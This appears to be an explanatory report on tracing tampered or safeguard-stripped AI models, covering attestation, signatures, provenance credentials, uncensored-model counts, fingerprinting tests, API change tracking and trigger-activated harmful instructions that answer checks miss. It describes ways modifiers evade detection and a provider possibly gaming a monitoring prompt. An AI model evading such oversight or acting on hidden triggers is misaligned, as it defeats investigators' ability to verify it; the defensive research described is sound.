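Strict checks can also reduce the number of systems that leave any record. Otsuka and colleagues warn that when employers block AI agents that lack approved credentials, staff with legitimate work to do move to unsanctioned tools for which the employer has no logs. A missing attestation would then be excellent evidence about the official chatbot, but it wouldn't help investigate one that a pharmacist had started using on her own phone.

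*From Models to Services* (2026) also covers checks that need no special hardware, such as statistically comparing an API's answers with those of a reference copy of the model.

### Phones that remember unapproved software

An attestation describes a program that the hardware loaded at a particular time, whereas the Knox Warranty Bit in Samsung's phones permanently records whether the phone has ever detected software or settings that Samsung hasn't approved. The bit is an electronic fuse, a tiny component that the phone can change from 0 to 1 but never back. According to Samsung's *Hardware-Backed Security*, the triggers include loading an unsigned kernel (the core of the operating system) and disabling a critical security feature.

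Nobody can reset the bit. A factory reset may make the phone usable again, but Samsung Pay and work profiles stay blocked, and data tied to the phone's hardware keys becomes inaccessible. Samsung's *My Knox cloud services solutions don’t start* says the only way to restore Knox services is to replace the main circuit board. Replacing the board would presumably also remove the evidence, though an investigator might notice that the board was new.

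Samsung's support page *My Knox cloud services solutions don't start* says that installing an older Android build sets the bit, but its page *Your device is not authorized to enter Knox mode* says that rolling back to a previous version doesn't. An investigator who finds the bit set should therefore be careful about ruling out an innocent downgrade.

The fuse holds only one bit, so it can't record who changed the software, when they did it or what they installed. The current owner may have changed it yesterday to customise the phone, or a previous owner may have changed it three years ago. The fuse also can't record later changes, so if a teenager sets the bit while experimenting and a thief installs spyware a year later, the second change leaves no further mark.

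Employers can have their phones report the bit automatically, and Samsung blocks some services when it is set. The bit is hard to ignore because it restricts what the phone can do as well as keeping a record. Few administrators would overlook a phone that couldn't open its work profile, whereas the pharmacy's filter stayed off for three weeks without anybody noticing.

Android's verified-boot state looks similar but is much easier to reverse. When a phone starts, Android checks its software and assigns a colour. Google's *VerifiedBootState* defines green as a full chain of trust from the startup software to every part that Android verifies. Orange means anyone can freely modify the device. According to the Android Open Source Project, yellow means the device is locked but accepts software signed with a custom key. Red means a check failed.

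An orange state shows that the owner has unlocked the phone, not that anyone has changed it. According to older Android Open Source Project documentation, unlocked devices always start in orange and locked ones in one of the other colours. The colour therefore depends on the phone's condition when it starts. Somebody could presumably unlock a phone, change its software, restore the original and relock it, and the next start would be green.

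Android can include this state in a remote attestation. A-SIT Plus lists the contents, which include whether the device is locked and a hash of the public key that authorised its software. Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* tells whoever checks the attestation to verify the signatures, confirm that the chain leads to Google's root key, and check whether any key in the chain has been revoked. The key's hash provides slightly more information than Samsung's single bit, because it might match the key of a known maker of custom Android software. However, it would identify who signed the software, not who installed it on the phone.

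### Whether the same idea would work for AI models

*AttestLLM* (2025) describes a related check for language models that run on phones and other personal devices. The developer hides watermarks, patterns that software can recognise, in the layers of an approved model. While the model runs, the device's trusted execution environment (TEE) checks a sample of layers and stops the model if the watermarks are missing. In tests on Llama, Qwen and Phi models, the check accepted approved versions and rejected those without watermarks.

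Repeating the check makes partial tampering hard to hide. In one calculation, an attacker has altered four of a model's 36 layers, and a single check has a 61% chance of missing them. A conversation of 1,000 tokens includes ten checks, so the chance of missing the change every time is:

0.61¹⁰ ≈ 0.7%

This stops an unapproved model from running but doesn't mark the device permanently. Once somebody restores the approved model, the device should pass again, so the pharmacy could confirm that a tablet is running the approved model today but not whether it was in March.

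A permanent fuse on an AI chip could fill that gap, but it would need a clear rule for what sets it. Samsung can decide which operating systems belong on its phones, but a chip in a data centre may run hundreds of customers' models, many of them fine-tuned for good reasons. The first legitimate change could set the fuse for every later customer. A fuse seems more practical for a device that ships with one approved model, such as a medical tablet.

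On such a device, the fuse could expose an incomplete log. Zhao and colleagues proved that hashes and signatures can't reveal an event that never entered the log, but a fuse that changes independently of the logging software provides separate evidence. If the fuse has gone from 0 to 1 and the log contains no unapproved change, either the log is missing an entry or the fuse changed by mistake. The investigator would still have to find out who was holding the tablet.

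## Signatures, tags and licences on downloadable models

Attestations and fuses need hardware that a manufacturer has locked down. If the pharmacy chain leaves its hosted service, downloads an open-weight model and runs the chatbot on a server in its own office, the model's developer does not control that server and never receives the customer's question.

Download records reveal little more about who has a model. Some developers require a login to download a model, but third parties who repost it don't have to, as Sokhansanj notes in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025). Hugging Face publishes the number of downloads for each repository (a page that holds a model's files), but not who made them. That number isn't a count of users, because a rented cloud server may download the model again each time the server starts.

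Outsiders can find some of the computers that run open-weight models. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes 293 days of internet scans that found 175,000 publicly accessible ones, operating outside the monitoring that hosted services provide by default. The scans would not have found a server behind the pharmacy's firewall.

Anything the outside world learns about a model's history has to come with the file or from the page where somebody published it.

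### A signature over the files

A large model usually comes as many files. The developer can hash each file and sign the list of hashes, which anyone who downloads the model can check. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, runs a project for signing models in this way. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes also signing claims about the model's training data, code and security scans. Each claim includes the model's hash, so nobody can pass off a claim about one file as a claim about another.

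An attacker might remove a popular model's refusals and upload the result with the original signature, under a name that looks like the developer's. The pharmacy's engineers would find that the hashes don't match. The attacker can't produce a new signature without the developer's key, but could leave the signature out, which the engineers would notice only if they expected one. Tan and colleagues don't assume that signed records will always be available.

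Signature checks do not stop someone from openly publishing an altered model. The modifier can upload it from their own account, call it "uncensored", and leave it unsigned. The developer's signature remains valid for the original files but does not cover the new ones. The modifier could also sign the altered model without revealing their identity, because Sigstore, the free signing service that Tan and colleagues use, normally ties a signature to a login such as an email account, which anyone can open under a false name.

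Harmless repackaging also stops a file from matching the developer's hash, and it is very common. At least 53.5% of the repositories that Sokhansanj studied contained files in a single format designed for ordinary computers. If the pharmacy's file doesn't match, the chain may have repackaged the model only to make it smaller. An investigator would have to compare the models' weights or behaviour to rule out a more serious change.

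Signatures are more useful to a company that refuses to run models without them. Tan and colleagues describe a checkpoint that examines each model before anyone in the company can use it, then allows, quarantines or blocks it and records the reasons. In their example, a team downloads a third-party model that has no signer and comes in a format that can run hidden code. The checkpoint quarantines the model and records what was missing. If a manager at the pharmacy released such a model from quarantine, a log of that decision would be better evidence of responsibility than anything in the file. The checkpoint is still a proposal, and the paper describes planned tests but no results.

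### Credentials that list a model's ingredients

The industry coalition C2PA is best known for a standard that records where photos and videos came from. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends the standard to models. A model's credential is a signed record of its type, the location of its files and their hashes. A fine-tuned model's credential also lists two "ingredients", the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. Each ingredient can have its own credential, which lets a reader trace the chain of parent models behind the fine-tuned one.

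The output can also have a credential, which lists the model that produced it and, optionally, the prompt. If everyone had used the system, an investigator could start from the customer's saved answer, identify the pharmacy's model, and follow the ingredients back to the transcripts and the original developer.

Whoever modifies a model writes and signs its credential, so they can list a harmless dataset in place of the real one. The credential is also separate from the model files it refers to, and those files work without it, so anyone who reposts the model can leave the credential out.

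LoRA creates a less obvious gap, because the small matrices it trains can be stored in a separate file, called an adapter, which users can add to the base model or remove. If the pharmacy added an adapter that weakens refusals to an untouched base model, the base model would still match its hash and its credential. C2PA says an adapter should have its own list of ingredients, but an investigator would have to know that an adapter was used before looking for that list.

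### Labels that modifiers add themselves

Hugging Face lets uploaders name a model's parent and training data on its page and add descriptive tags. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied 851,000 models on the site and found that this information was often missing. They paid trained annotators to fill in details, including parentage, for 2,875 of the most popular models. Models that disclosed available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but 39% in 2025.

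People who remove safeguards are often open about it, presumably because a word like "uncensored" attracts the users they want. The labels seem broadly accurate. Sokhansanj tested 20 models that appeared, from their names and pages, to have had their safeguards removed. On average they complied with 80.0% of 50 unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified models. They still refused some requests, so the label doesn't establish that a model would have given a particular harmful answer.

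The parent and dataset fields can expose a model that has no such label. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose page didn't mention safeguards but listed a training dataset known to contain harmful material. In the paper's tests, the model responded to 51 of 55 harmful prompts without refusing.

They built software that looks for such connections across thousands of pages. It correctly classified 98.85% of a set of labelled models, compared with 74.18% for a simple search for words such as "uncensored". The researchers had taken the labels largely from tags and descriptions, so the test mostly measured agreement with what uploaders declared. The software also made mistakes, such as classifying an official Llama model as uncensored when the model had undergone safety training and its page only warned about risky outputs.

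Hugging Face adds a content flag, "Not-For-All-Audience", to some models. Lin and colleagues found it on 1,916 of the 11,598 uncensored models they identified, or 16.52%. They explain that the site depends on users to report models that break its content policy. A missing flag doesn't show that a model still has its safeguards, since about five in six of the uncensored models had no flag.

### Why the counts differ

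10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the most detailed recent count of uncensored models. The company searched Hugging Face for telltale words, went through the pages of 15 prolific accounts, and had GPT-5 sort the 17,727 results. This left 12,360 repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. These were 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 blends of several models and 178 harmful datasets. Three accounts made 52% of the copies.

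Two news reports from May 2026 give other figures. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* counts the models on Hugging Face that carry one label, which people who modify models apply to their own work. The Irish Times, republishing a Financial Times investigation, quotes the maker of a program that automatically removes a model's refusals.

| Source | Date of data | What it counted | Number |
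|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without working safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories with certain words in their names, tags or descriptions | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Repositories that GPT-5 linked to deliberate removal | 12,360 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Models with one self-applied label | Over 6,000 |
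| The Irish Times | May 2026 | Models made with one program, according to its maker | Over 3,500 |

Compressed copies explain much of the confusion. They make up 8,647 of the models that Lin and colleagues found, which leaves 2,951. 10a Labs' total falls to 4,018 without repackaged copies and datasets. The two reduced counts are fairly close, given that the second is from eight months later.

The definitions still differ. Lin and colleagues include Mistral-7B-v0.1, an official release that they say never had moderation mechanisms, so nobody had removed a safeguard from it. Sokhansanj searched for words including "roleplay", which could also turn up models with their refusals intact. 10a Labs didn't check GPT-5's decisions against human judgement.

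Download counts are even harder to compare. Sokhansanj's repositories had 43.1 million downloads in total, while the average that Lin and colleagues report implies about 179 million for theirs. Mistral-7B-v0.1 alone accounts for almost 20 million of those.

The program's maker told the Financial Times that people had used it to make 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. The number of models looks high. According to 10a Labs, modifiers published about 338 modified models a month in the four and a half months after the program's release, up from 89 before, not counting repackaged copies. The program produced a little over half of them, or roughly 800 by early March. The maker may have included repackaged copies, or models that 10a Labs missed.

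The best way to estimate how often people remove safeguards is to count the originals. The number of copies is the best guide to how hard the resulting models would be to withdraw. None of these figures shows how many people use the models.

### From the file to the person

Suppose the pharmacy's investigators find that the model on the server has the same hash as a compressed copy on Hugging Face. The copy's page names its parent model, which has its own page describing it as uncensored. These pages, which are better records than many companies keep of their own filters, could show the investigators within an hour that somebody deliberately removed the model's refusals, which account published the result, and when.

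The first account investigators find probably doesn't belong to whoever modified the model. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 accounts that published original uncensored models and at least 1,011 that repackaged them. Only 24% of the publishers were also repackagers. One of the three biggest repackagers had posted more than 26,000 models, including 364 in the study. An account that large may repackage an uncensored model without anyone choosing to, so investigators would have to trace the repackaged model to its parent before deciding who removed the refusals.

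10a Labs traced repositories through their declared parents but couldn't identify the original foundation model for 777 of the 12,360. Most of these were repackaged copies with custom names and no parent listed. Each of the 777 still has an account that uploaded it.

The account name is usually a pseudonym. 10a Labs did not try to identify anyone. Sokhansanj found company records that suggest who runs one popular account, but he says he can't be certain and considers this typical of a community where identifying yourself is optional. Some modifiers are much easier to find. 10a Labs describes a commercial AI service that commissioned a model with its safeguards removed, branded it as its own and sells access to it. Other people have since repackaged that model 73 times.

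Hugging Face has more detailed download records than it publishes. Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work there, used its internal records to count at most one download per user per day, so the site must have some way of telling users apart. An investigator with a court order might learn more than the public pages show, but not about someone who got the file from another site or from a friend.

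The label may be most useful as evidence of what the pharmacy chain knew. If the chain's engineers downloaded a file with "uncensored" in its name, the chain can hardly claim it expected the model to refuse dangerous requests. That claim would be more believable if a repackager had renamed the file without saying which model it was made from. Either way, the chain is a registered company with an address, unlike the account that removed the refusals.

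### What a takedown achieves

Hugging Face can delete a repository or an account. After 10a Labs collected its data, the second-largest repackager disappeared from the site along with its models, which had included 936 of the copies in the study. 10a Labs doesn't explain why, and the owner may have closed the account. 10a Labs says copies of those models survive elsewhere but doesn't count them.

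Models also spread between sites. Lin and colleagues searched five other platforms for their 11,598 models and found 3,826 on at least one, with pages that named Hugging Face as the source. Deleting the originals would leave those copies in place.

10a Labs concludes that removing originals does little to reduce supply, because each has an average of 2.4 repackaged copies. But one account's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, an average of more than nine each, while the rest averaged fewer than two. An early takedown could remove the only public source of a model that nobody has copied yet.

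Acting against the big repackagers would affect more copies, since three accounts made over half of them. It would also make the models harder to use, because software developers tend to choose versions that are easy to install. However, much of the repackaging is semi-automated, and other accounts could take it over. The program's maker told NPR that he is working to keep it available even if platforms delete the models.

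Legitimate users, such as security researchers or police simulating a terrorist attack, would also lose access. It isn't clear how common harmful uses are. 10a Labs classified 25% of the 1,643 applications it found on the code-sharing site GitHub as explicitly malicious. Lin and colleagues put only 14 of their 229 GitHub applications (6%) in their malicious categories, which were sexual role-play and storytelling. The two teams used different definitions, and both relied mainly on the projects' own disclosures.

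A takedown can also destroy evidence, because the deleted page may have been the only record of the parent model, the upload date and the account. Before deleting a repository, a platform should save the page, the file hashes and the account details, so that anyone who finds a copy years later can match it to its source.

### Licences that forbid removing safeguards

Developers can use a licence to prohibit changes that they can't technically prevent. NVIDIA's Open Model License Agreement automatically ends a user's rights if they bypass, disable or weaken a safety guardrail in the model, unless they put in place a "substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". The April 2025 version had no such exception. A separate NVIDIA community licence (2025) also prohibits bypassing safeguards.

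The exception makes sense for the pharmacy chain, which might remove refusals that stop its chatbot from discussing medicines at all and add a filter for dangerous doses. But the clause doesn't define "substantially similar", so the chain and NVIDIA could disagree about whether the filter was good enough.

The clause also doesn't mention intent, so it covers anyone who reduces the "efficacy" of a guardrail, even by accident. If trained refusals count as a guardrail, the pharmacy could lose its licence by fine-tuning the model on its pharmacists' transcripts, possibly without the pharmacy or the licensor noticing.

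Which licence came with the model also matters. NVIDIA (2026) released a new Open Model Agreement on 2 April, which confirms that users may create and distribute derivative works, meaning altered versions. A forum user, \_\_JockY\_\_, posted a comparison suggesting that another of the company's newer licences, for its Nemotron models, drops the guardrail clause. A forum post is weak evidence on a legal question, so anyone relying on the clause should read the licence for the exact model and version, and an investigator should save a copy.

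Other licences allow changes but require people to disclose them. NVIDIA (2023) required anyone who modified its AI Foundation Models to put prominent notices in the changed files. The widely used Apache 2.0 licence, under which OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, has a similar rule. A notice requirement helps an investigator more than a ban does, because a modifier who obeys it leaves a record. But the notice doesn't have to describe the change, so "modified by" could refer to anything from a new file format to the removal of every refusal.

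To enforce a ban on removing safeguards, a developer has to show that the model was derived from its own, that someone removed a safeguard, and who did it. The public labels often help with the first two. Identifying the person is difficult when they used a pseudonymous account, so the developer may find it easier to ask the platform to take the model down or to pursue a company that uses it.

Finding such a company can take some investigation. Lin and colleagues identified the models behind web applications by checking settings pages, user discussions and network traffic. One application had renamed its two uncensored models "LLMv1" and "LLMv2", and the researchers identified them from its users' conversations.

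The researchers found 52 applications running 98 uncensored open-weight models. The licences of 25 of those models restricted commercial use, and 25 of the applications, nearly half, were breaching such terms. A developer can check for these breaches more simply than for breaches of a guardrail clause, because it doesn't need to test whether a model refuses requests. The breaches concerned commercial use rather than the removal of safeguards, and the researchers didn't examine whether any developer had responded, so the study can't show whether anyone has enforced a guardrail clause.

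## Detecting a changed model when no record exists

Suppose the pharmacy chain bought its chatbot from a small vendor that kept no logs, publishes no credentials and claims to have trained the model itself. Investigators want to know whether the vendor started from somebody else's open-weight model. If it did, they could compare the chatbot with the original. They also want to know whether the model changed shortly before the customer asked her question. Without records, they have to examine the model's answers or its weights.

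### How often two models choose the same word

Fine-tuning usually leaves most of a model's behavior unchanged. Given the start of an unusual sentence, two related models will often continue it with the same word. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test based on this similarity for investigators who can send prompts to a model but can't see inside it.

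The investigator chooses random snippets of text, avoiding ones like "To be or not to", which almost any model would finish the same way. They send each snippet to the suspect model and its suspected parent and compare the first token of each reply. The similarity, μ, is the share of snippets on which the two tokens match.

A similarity of 60% means little on its own, because unrelated models often agree too. The investigator therefore also measures how often the suspect model agrees with several control models, which resemble the suspected parent but can't be the suspect's ancestors. For each control, with similarity μᵢ, there are two hypotheses:

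H₀: μ ≤ μᵢ

H₁: μ > μᵢ

The investigator concludes that the suspect derives from the parent only after rejecting H₀ for every control. Suppose the chatbot agrees with the suspected parent on 620 of 1,000 snippets and with the closest control on 540. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large would appear about once in 7,000 tries. Each extra control adds another chance of a fluke, so Nikolić and colleagues tighten the thresholds to keep the total risk at 5%. With ten controls, the smallest p-value can be at most 0.5%, the next at most 0.56%, and so on up to 5% for the largest.

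They tried this on over 600 models from Hugging Face, none larger than four billion parameters, searching all the possible parents for each model. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the matches were correct (precision), and the test found 80–90% of the derived models (recall). When they named one suspected parent in advance, precision was close to 100%. Choosing prompts to which known models tend to give different answers cut the number of prompts needed to about 500.

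On the collection of smaller models, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. A larger sample can reveal fainter similarities, some of which come from similar training data rather than descent.

The choice of controls matters even more. With only four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55% in one collection and below 10% in the other, which included specialised medical and coding models. An investigator who compared the pharmacy's chatbot only with general-purpose controls might mistake any medical model for its parent.

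Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found a case where the similarity test gives a false positive. Two research models from the Pythia family were trained separately on nearly the same text. Their outputs matched on 79.8% of prompts, whereas one of them matched its own fine-tuned version on only 77.1%. The test gave a p-value of about 0.00001 for the two separate models, so an investigator would have confidently declared them related. Including a similarly trained model among the controls might prevent this mistake, but Nikolić and colleagues warn that controls trained on very similar data can make the test miss real descent.

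### Traces of the training order

Kuditipudi and colleagues propose a test that avoids this problem. They named it after the palimpsest, a scraped and reused parchment that keeps faint traces of the old writing. Language models are slightly better at predicting text they saw late in training than text they saw early. Developers normally shuffle their training data into a random order, so a model that predicts the later passages of one particular shuffle better than the earlier ones probably descends from that training run.

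The developer takes a large sample of passages from its training data and measures how likely the suspect model finds each one. Some passages are easier to predict than others, so the developer subtracts the same measurement from an unrelated reference model. The test statistic is:

s = ρ(log P(xᵢ) − log P₀(xᵢ), tᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a passage, tᵢ is its place in the training order, and P and P₀ are the probabilities from the suspect model and the reference model. The rank correlation, ρ, runs from −1 to 1 and is close to zero for an unrelated model.

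Because the developer shuffled the training documents at random, this test gives an exact p-value. The p-value is valid even if the vendor trained on the same documents, as long as the vendor's training run was independent of the developer's shuffle. The test classifies the two Pythia models that the similarity test wrongly matched as unrelated.

The researchers tested 41 derivatives of Pythia and OLMo, two model families with public training data. All 12 OLMo derivatives had p-values below 0.0001, and 25 of the 29 Pythia derivatives had p-values of at most 10⁻⁸. The test missed or barely detected three small Pythia derivatives (p-values of 0.03, 0.33 and 0.64). All three had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so someone could evade the test this way only by damaging the model.

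The test also revealed that one Pythia model was mislabelled. Its developers documented it as trained on data with the duplicates removed, but its behaviour matches the order of the data with duplicates (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰).

The correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. For a commercial API, Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that 64 million tokens would typically bring the p-value below 0.001. They put the cost at $179, using May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini. The API doesn't have to return probabilities, because the developer can estimate them from repeated replies.

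Investigators who can't query the model and have only its output are in a weaker position. One version of the test counts phrases that the output shares with each batch of training data. On an unmodified Pythia model, it took 1.28 million tokens of output to reach a median p-value of 0.025. Another version repeats the last part of training on reshuffled data and checks whether the output fits the original model better than the retrained ones. With 640 tokens from a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model, the median p-value was 0.0014, but the p-value varied widely. With 96 tokens, about the length of a short chatbot answer, the median was 0.13, so the injured customer's screenshot would be close to useless for this purpose.

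The bigger obstacle is that the test requires someone to know the training order. Developers can run the test on their own models, but many are reluctant to publish their data. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of one part, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders can check the result. An outside check would be important in a licence dispute, because the developer has an interest in finding a match.

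### Comparing the weights

If the vendor hands over the model file, investigators can do much better. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) look for traces of the random numbers that a developer puts in a model before training.

Each layer of a model contains thousands of hidden units, which calculate intermediate results. Their order is arbitrary, but fine-tuning normally preserves it. The software pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If the models are related, unit 1 tends to pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. If they are unrelated, the pairs come out in random order. With only ten units, the chance of getting all the pairs in order by luck would be:

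1 ÷ 10! = 1 in 3,628,800

The software doesn't require a perfect match. It calculates the rank correlation between the two orders and converts this into an exact p-value.

Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same design as Llama 2 and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the company Mistral, derives from Meta's Llama 2-70B.

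Someone who modifies a model can defeat the exact test by shuffling the hidden units and rearranging their connections to match. The model still gives the same answers, but its units no longer line up with the original's. A second test realigns the units before comparing them, and it worked even after the researchers retrained whole layers from scratch. This second test doesn't give an exact p-value, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs of models were distributed much as p-values should be.

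Neither test would catch a vendor who trained a new model to imitate another model's answers, a process called distillation. The new model starts from its own random numbers, so Zhu and colleagues count it as independent.

### After further training, merging or compression

A modifier may train a model further, merge it with others, or compress it. The three methods have different evidence for each:

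| Method | Further training | Merging | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues: matching answers | Found 80–90% of derived models | Not separated in the main results | Not separated in the main results |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues: training order | p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ after 544 billion more tokens, and below 10⁻⁴ for another model after 2.3 trillion | The 41 derivatives included averages of several fine-tuned models | Not among the changes tested |
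| Zhu and colleagues: weights | Detected after 750 billion more tokens | Found layers that StripedHyena-7B shares with Mistral-7B | Traced the layers of two smaller Llama 3.2 models to Llama 3.1-8B |

Further training is the smallest obstacle to detecting a changed model. Zhu and colleagues' test covered 750 billion tokens of further training, more than a third of the amount originally used to train Llama 2. Removing refusals would take a tiny fraction of those 750 billion tokens.

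Merged models are harder to trace because they have several parents. *SELF* (2025), which also compares weights, correctly linked the merged model EvoLLM-jp-7B to its parents. *modelDNA* (2026) aims to break a merged model down into its parents, which matters for assigning blame because safeguards may have been missing from only one of them.

Most of the compression results are for pruning, which removes parts of a model. *SELF* also detected pruned versions of Llama 2. The repackaged copies on Hugging Face usually store each weight with fewer digits instead. This changes every weight slightly but leaves the units in the same order, so weight comparison should still work.

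Newer methods reduce each model to a compact fingerprint. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) calculates one number per layer from the weights, without running the model. This could make it practical to search a large library of models for possible parent models before applying a slower test.

### Descent is not removal

A match shows only that two models share a history. The p-value would be just as small whether the vendor fine-tuned the parent to be more cautious about medicines or removed all its refusals.

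The match may not identify the immediate parent. Two separate fine-tunes of Llama are related to each other as well as to Llama, so both weight tests would link them. If the investigators compared the chatbot with an "uncensored" Llama from Hugging Face, they would get a match even if the vendor had never downloaded it. They should also test the official model and other derivatives to see which is closest. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) tries to make such distinctions by separating models that share a base from those that only belong to the same series.

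After finding the likely parent, investigators can run the same before-and-after test of refusals that a fine-tuning provider would. If the chatbot's model refuses far fewer dangerous questions than its parent, somebody probably weakened the refusals. The vendor may have done this, or may have downloaded in good faith a version that someone else had already modified. Weights don't contain a name or a date, so investigators would still need the public labels on model pages, the vendor's emails or a court order to learn who made the change and when.

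### Whether a served model has changed since yesterday

The provider of a hosted model can replace it without telling anyone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect the change from outside.

Before choosing each token, a model assigns a probability to every possible token. Some APIs report the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called logprobs. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record up to 20 logprobs. These contain much more information than the token, which may stay the same after the model changes.

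Logprobs vary a little even when nothing has changed, because the provider processes requests in batches and on different machines. The method therefore takes several samples from each period, averages the logprob for each token, and calculates the average difference:

S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here n is the number of tokens, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the average logprobs of token i in the two periods. Suppose one token's average moves from −0.50 to −0.62 and another's from −1.20 to −1.00. The differences are 0.12 and 0.20, so S is 0.16. To check whether that is unusually large, the software mixes the samples from both periods, splits them at random many times, and counts how often S comes out at least as large.

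Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small models by fine-tuning them, adding noise or removing weights. They compared their method with a multiple-choice test and with a statistical comparison of longer answers:

| Method | Chance of ranking a changed model above an unchanged one | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprobs of one token | 91.5% | $0.14 |
| Multiple-choice algebra questions | 87.8% | $332 |
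| Comparison of 50-token answers | 67.0% | $146 |

The margins of error for the first two methods overlap, so the best reason to use logprobs is their price, which is at least 1,000 times lower. They are also better at detecting very small changes, including a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

Changes made with LoRA were much harder to detect. After one step, LoRA had moved the weights of one model about 3,000 times less than ordinary fine-tuning. This is worrying because removing refusals with LoRA takes little compute. But the changes in the benchmark were gentle and came from training on ordinary conversations. Somebody removing refusals would probably train for longer and change the model more.

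The researchers then checked 189 hosted models from ten providers hourly, for over four months in total. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same. They had no way to confirm the changes. When asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers declined to give details and two didn't reply.

The pharmacy could use the same method to create its own record. If it had tracked the vendor's model from the start, it could show roughly which day the model changed, even if the vendor had kept no log. But it can't collect logprobs for past days, so tracking that began after the accident would reveal only later changes, including any attempt by the vendor to quietly fix the model.

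Only 23% of the hosted models the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned token log probabilities (logprobs). A provider trying to hide a change could also recognise the test prompt, the letter "x", and return results from before the change, although varying the prompt would make this harder.

The method can't show whether a detected change is a new system prompt, retrained weights or just a different graphics chip. It would probably miss the pharmacy's original problem, because a separate medical filter doesn't alter the model's probabilities and is unlikely to block the letter "x".

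### Tampering that doesn't show in the answers

Companies often check a chatbot by giving it test questions and having another model judge the answers. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this method would reveal tampering with the system.

In one study, researchers built AI systems from six components: the model, the system prompt, the tools, the documents the system could search, the supporting software, and the program that edits its answers. They changed one component at a time and compared answers from the clean and tampered systems on 120 tasks, repeating this nine times with different models and random seeds. As an alternative, they hashed every component and compared the hashes with a list made in advance.

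| Check | Clean systems accepted | Tampered systems accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules applied to answers | 97.6% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B judging answers | 99.9% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5-nano judging answers | 99.7% | 94.1% |
| Comparing hashes | 100% | 0% |

The answer checks in the table accepted most tampered answers, and the most capable judge accepted the most. Many of the changes left the answers correct, so accepting them wasn't necessarily poor judgement. Su and colleagues also asked GPT-5-nano to look specifically for signs of tampering, but it flagged 54.0% of clean answers and 52.6% of those from systems with altered prompts.

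The perfect score for hashes covers only changes to components on the list. When the researchers added an instruction to the chat template, which formats messages for the model and wasn't on the list, 77.5% of the answers changed but the hashes still matched. A harmless rewording of the system prompt made the check fail even though no decisions changed. An identity check, like any comparison of hashes, shows only whether a listed component differs.

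It also needs a trustworthy list made before the incident, which investigators in this situation don't have. Hardware attestation can make such a list more reliable, but it can't create one afterwards.

Model fingerprinting, which tries to identify a model from its answers, also fails to detect a change made only to the prompt. Su and colleagues' version chose the right model out of three 76.7% of the time, but even a perfect fingerprint would not reveal new instructions, because the model is still the same. If the pharmacy's vendor told an untouched official model to "always give a specific dose", every test of descent would correctly identify it as the official model.

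Su and colleagues made this harder to detect by adding a harmful instruction that took effect only when a trigger word appeared. One model made exactly the same decisions as before on the ordinary tasks, but 81% of its answers to 58 questions containing the trigger were harmful.

They also prove a limit on any check that relies on answers to randomly chosen questions:

advantage ≤ N × ε

A check's advantage is how much more often it flags the tampered system than the clean one. This advantage is at most Nε, where N is the number of questions and ε is the average difference between the two systems' answers, measured as a probability. If the systems differ on one question in 10,000, asking 100 questions gives an advantage of at most one percentage point. If they never differ on the questions in the test set, asking more of those questions won't help detect the tampering.

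Unlike someone testing in advance, an investigator already knows that the customer's question produced a harmful answer. This is an advantage because Su and colleagues found that checks worked far better when they tested the behaviour that had changed. Their fixed rules accepted 61.9% of answers from the system that edited its output, but none of its answers on tasks about protecting secrets. Investigators should therefore start with the customer's exact words and vary them gradually, instead of running a general safety test.

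### Presenting an error rate as evidence

If the test's assumptions hold, a p-value of 0.001 means that a result at least this strong would occur about once in 1,000 tests of unrelated models. An expert cannot conclude from this alone that there is a 99.9% chance the vendor copied the model, because that chance also depends on the other evidence.

One way to keep these apart is to report how much the result should change the odds. Suppose a test finds 85% of derived models and wrongly matches 1% of unrelated ones. A match is then 85 times as likely if the vendor copied the model:

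0.85 ÷ 0.01 = 85

If other evidence had already put the chance of copying at 50%, a match would raise it to about 99%. If the vendor were one of 100 equally plausible suspects, a match would raise the chance from 1% to only about 46%. The expert can defend the likelihood ratio of 85, but the judge or jury decides the starting odds.

For the same reason, the precision that Nikolić and colleagues report applies only to their own mix of related and unrelated models.

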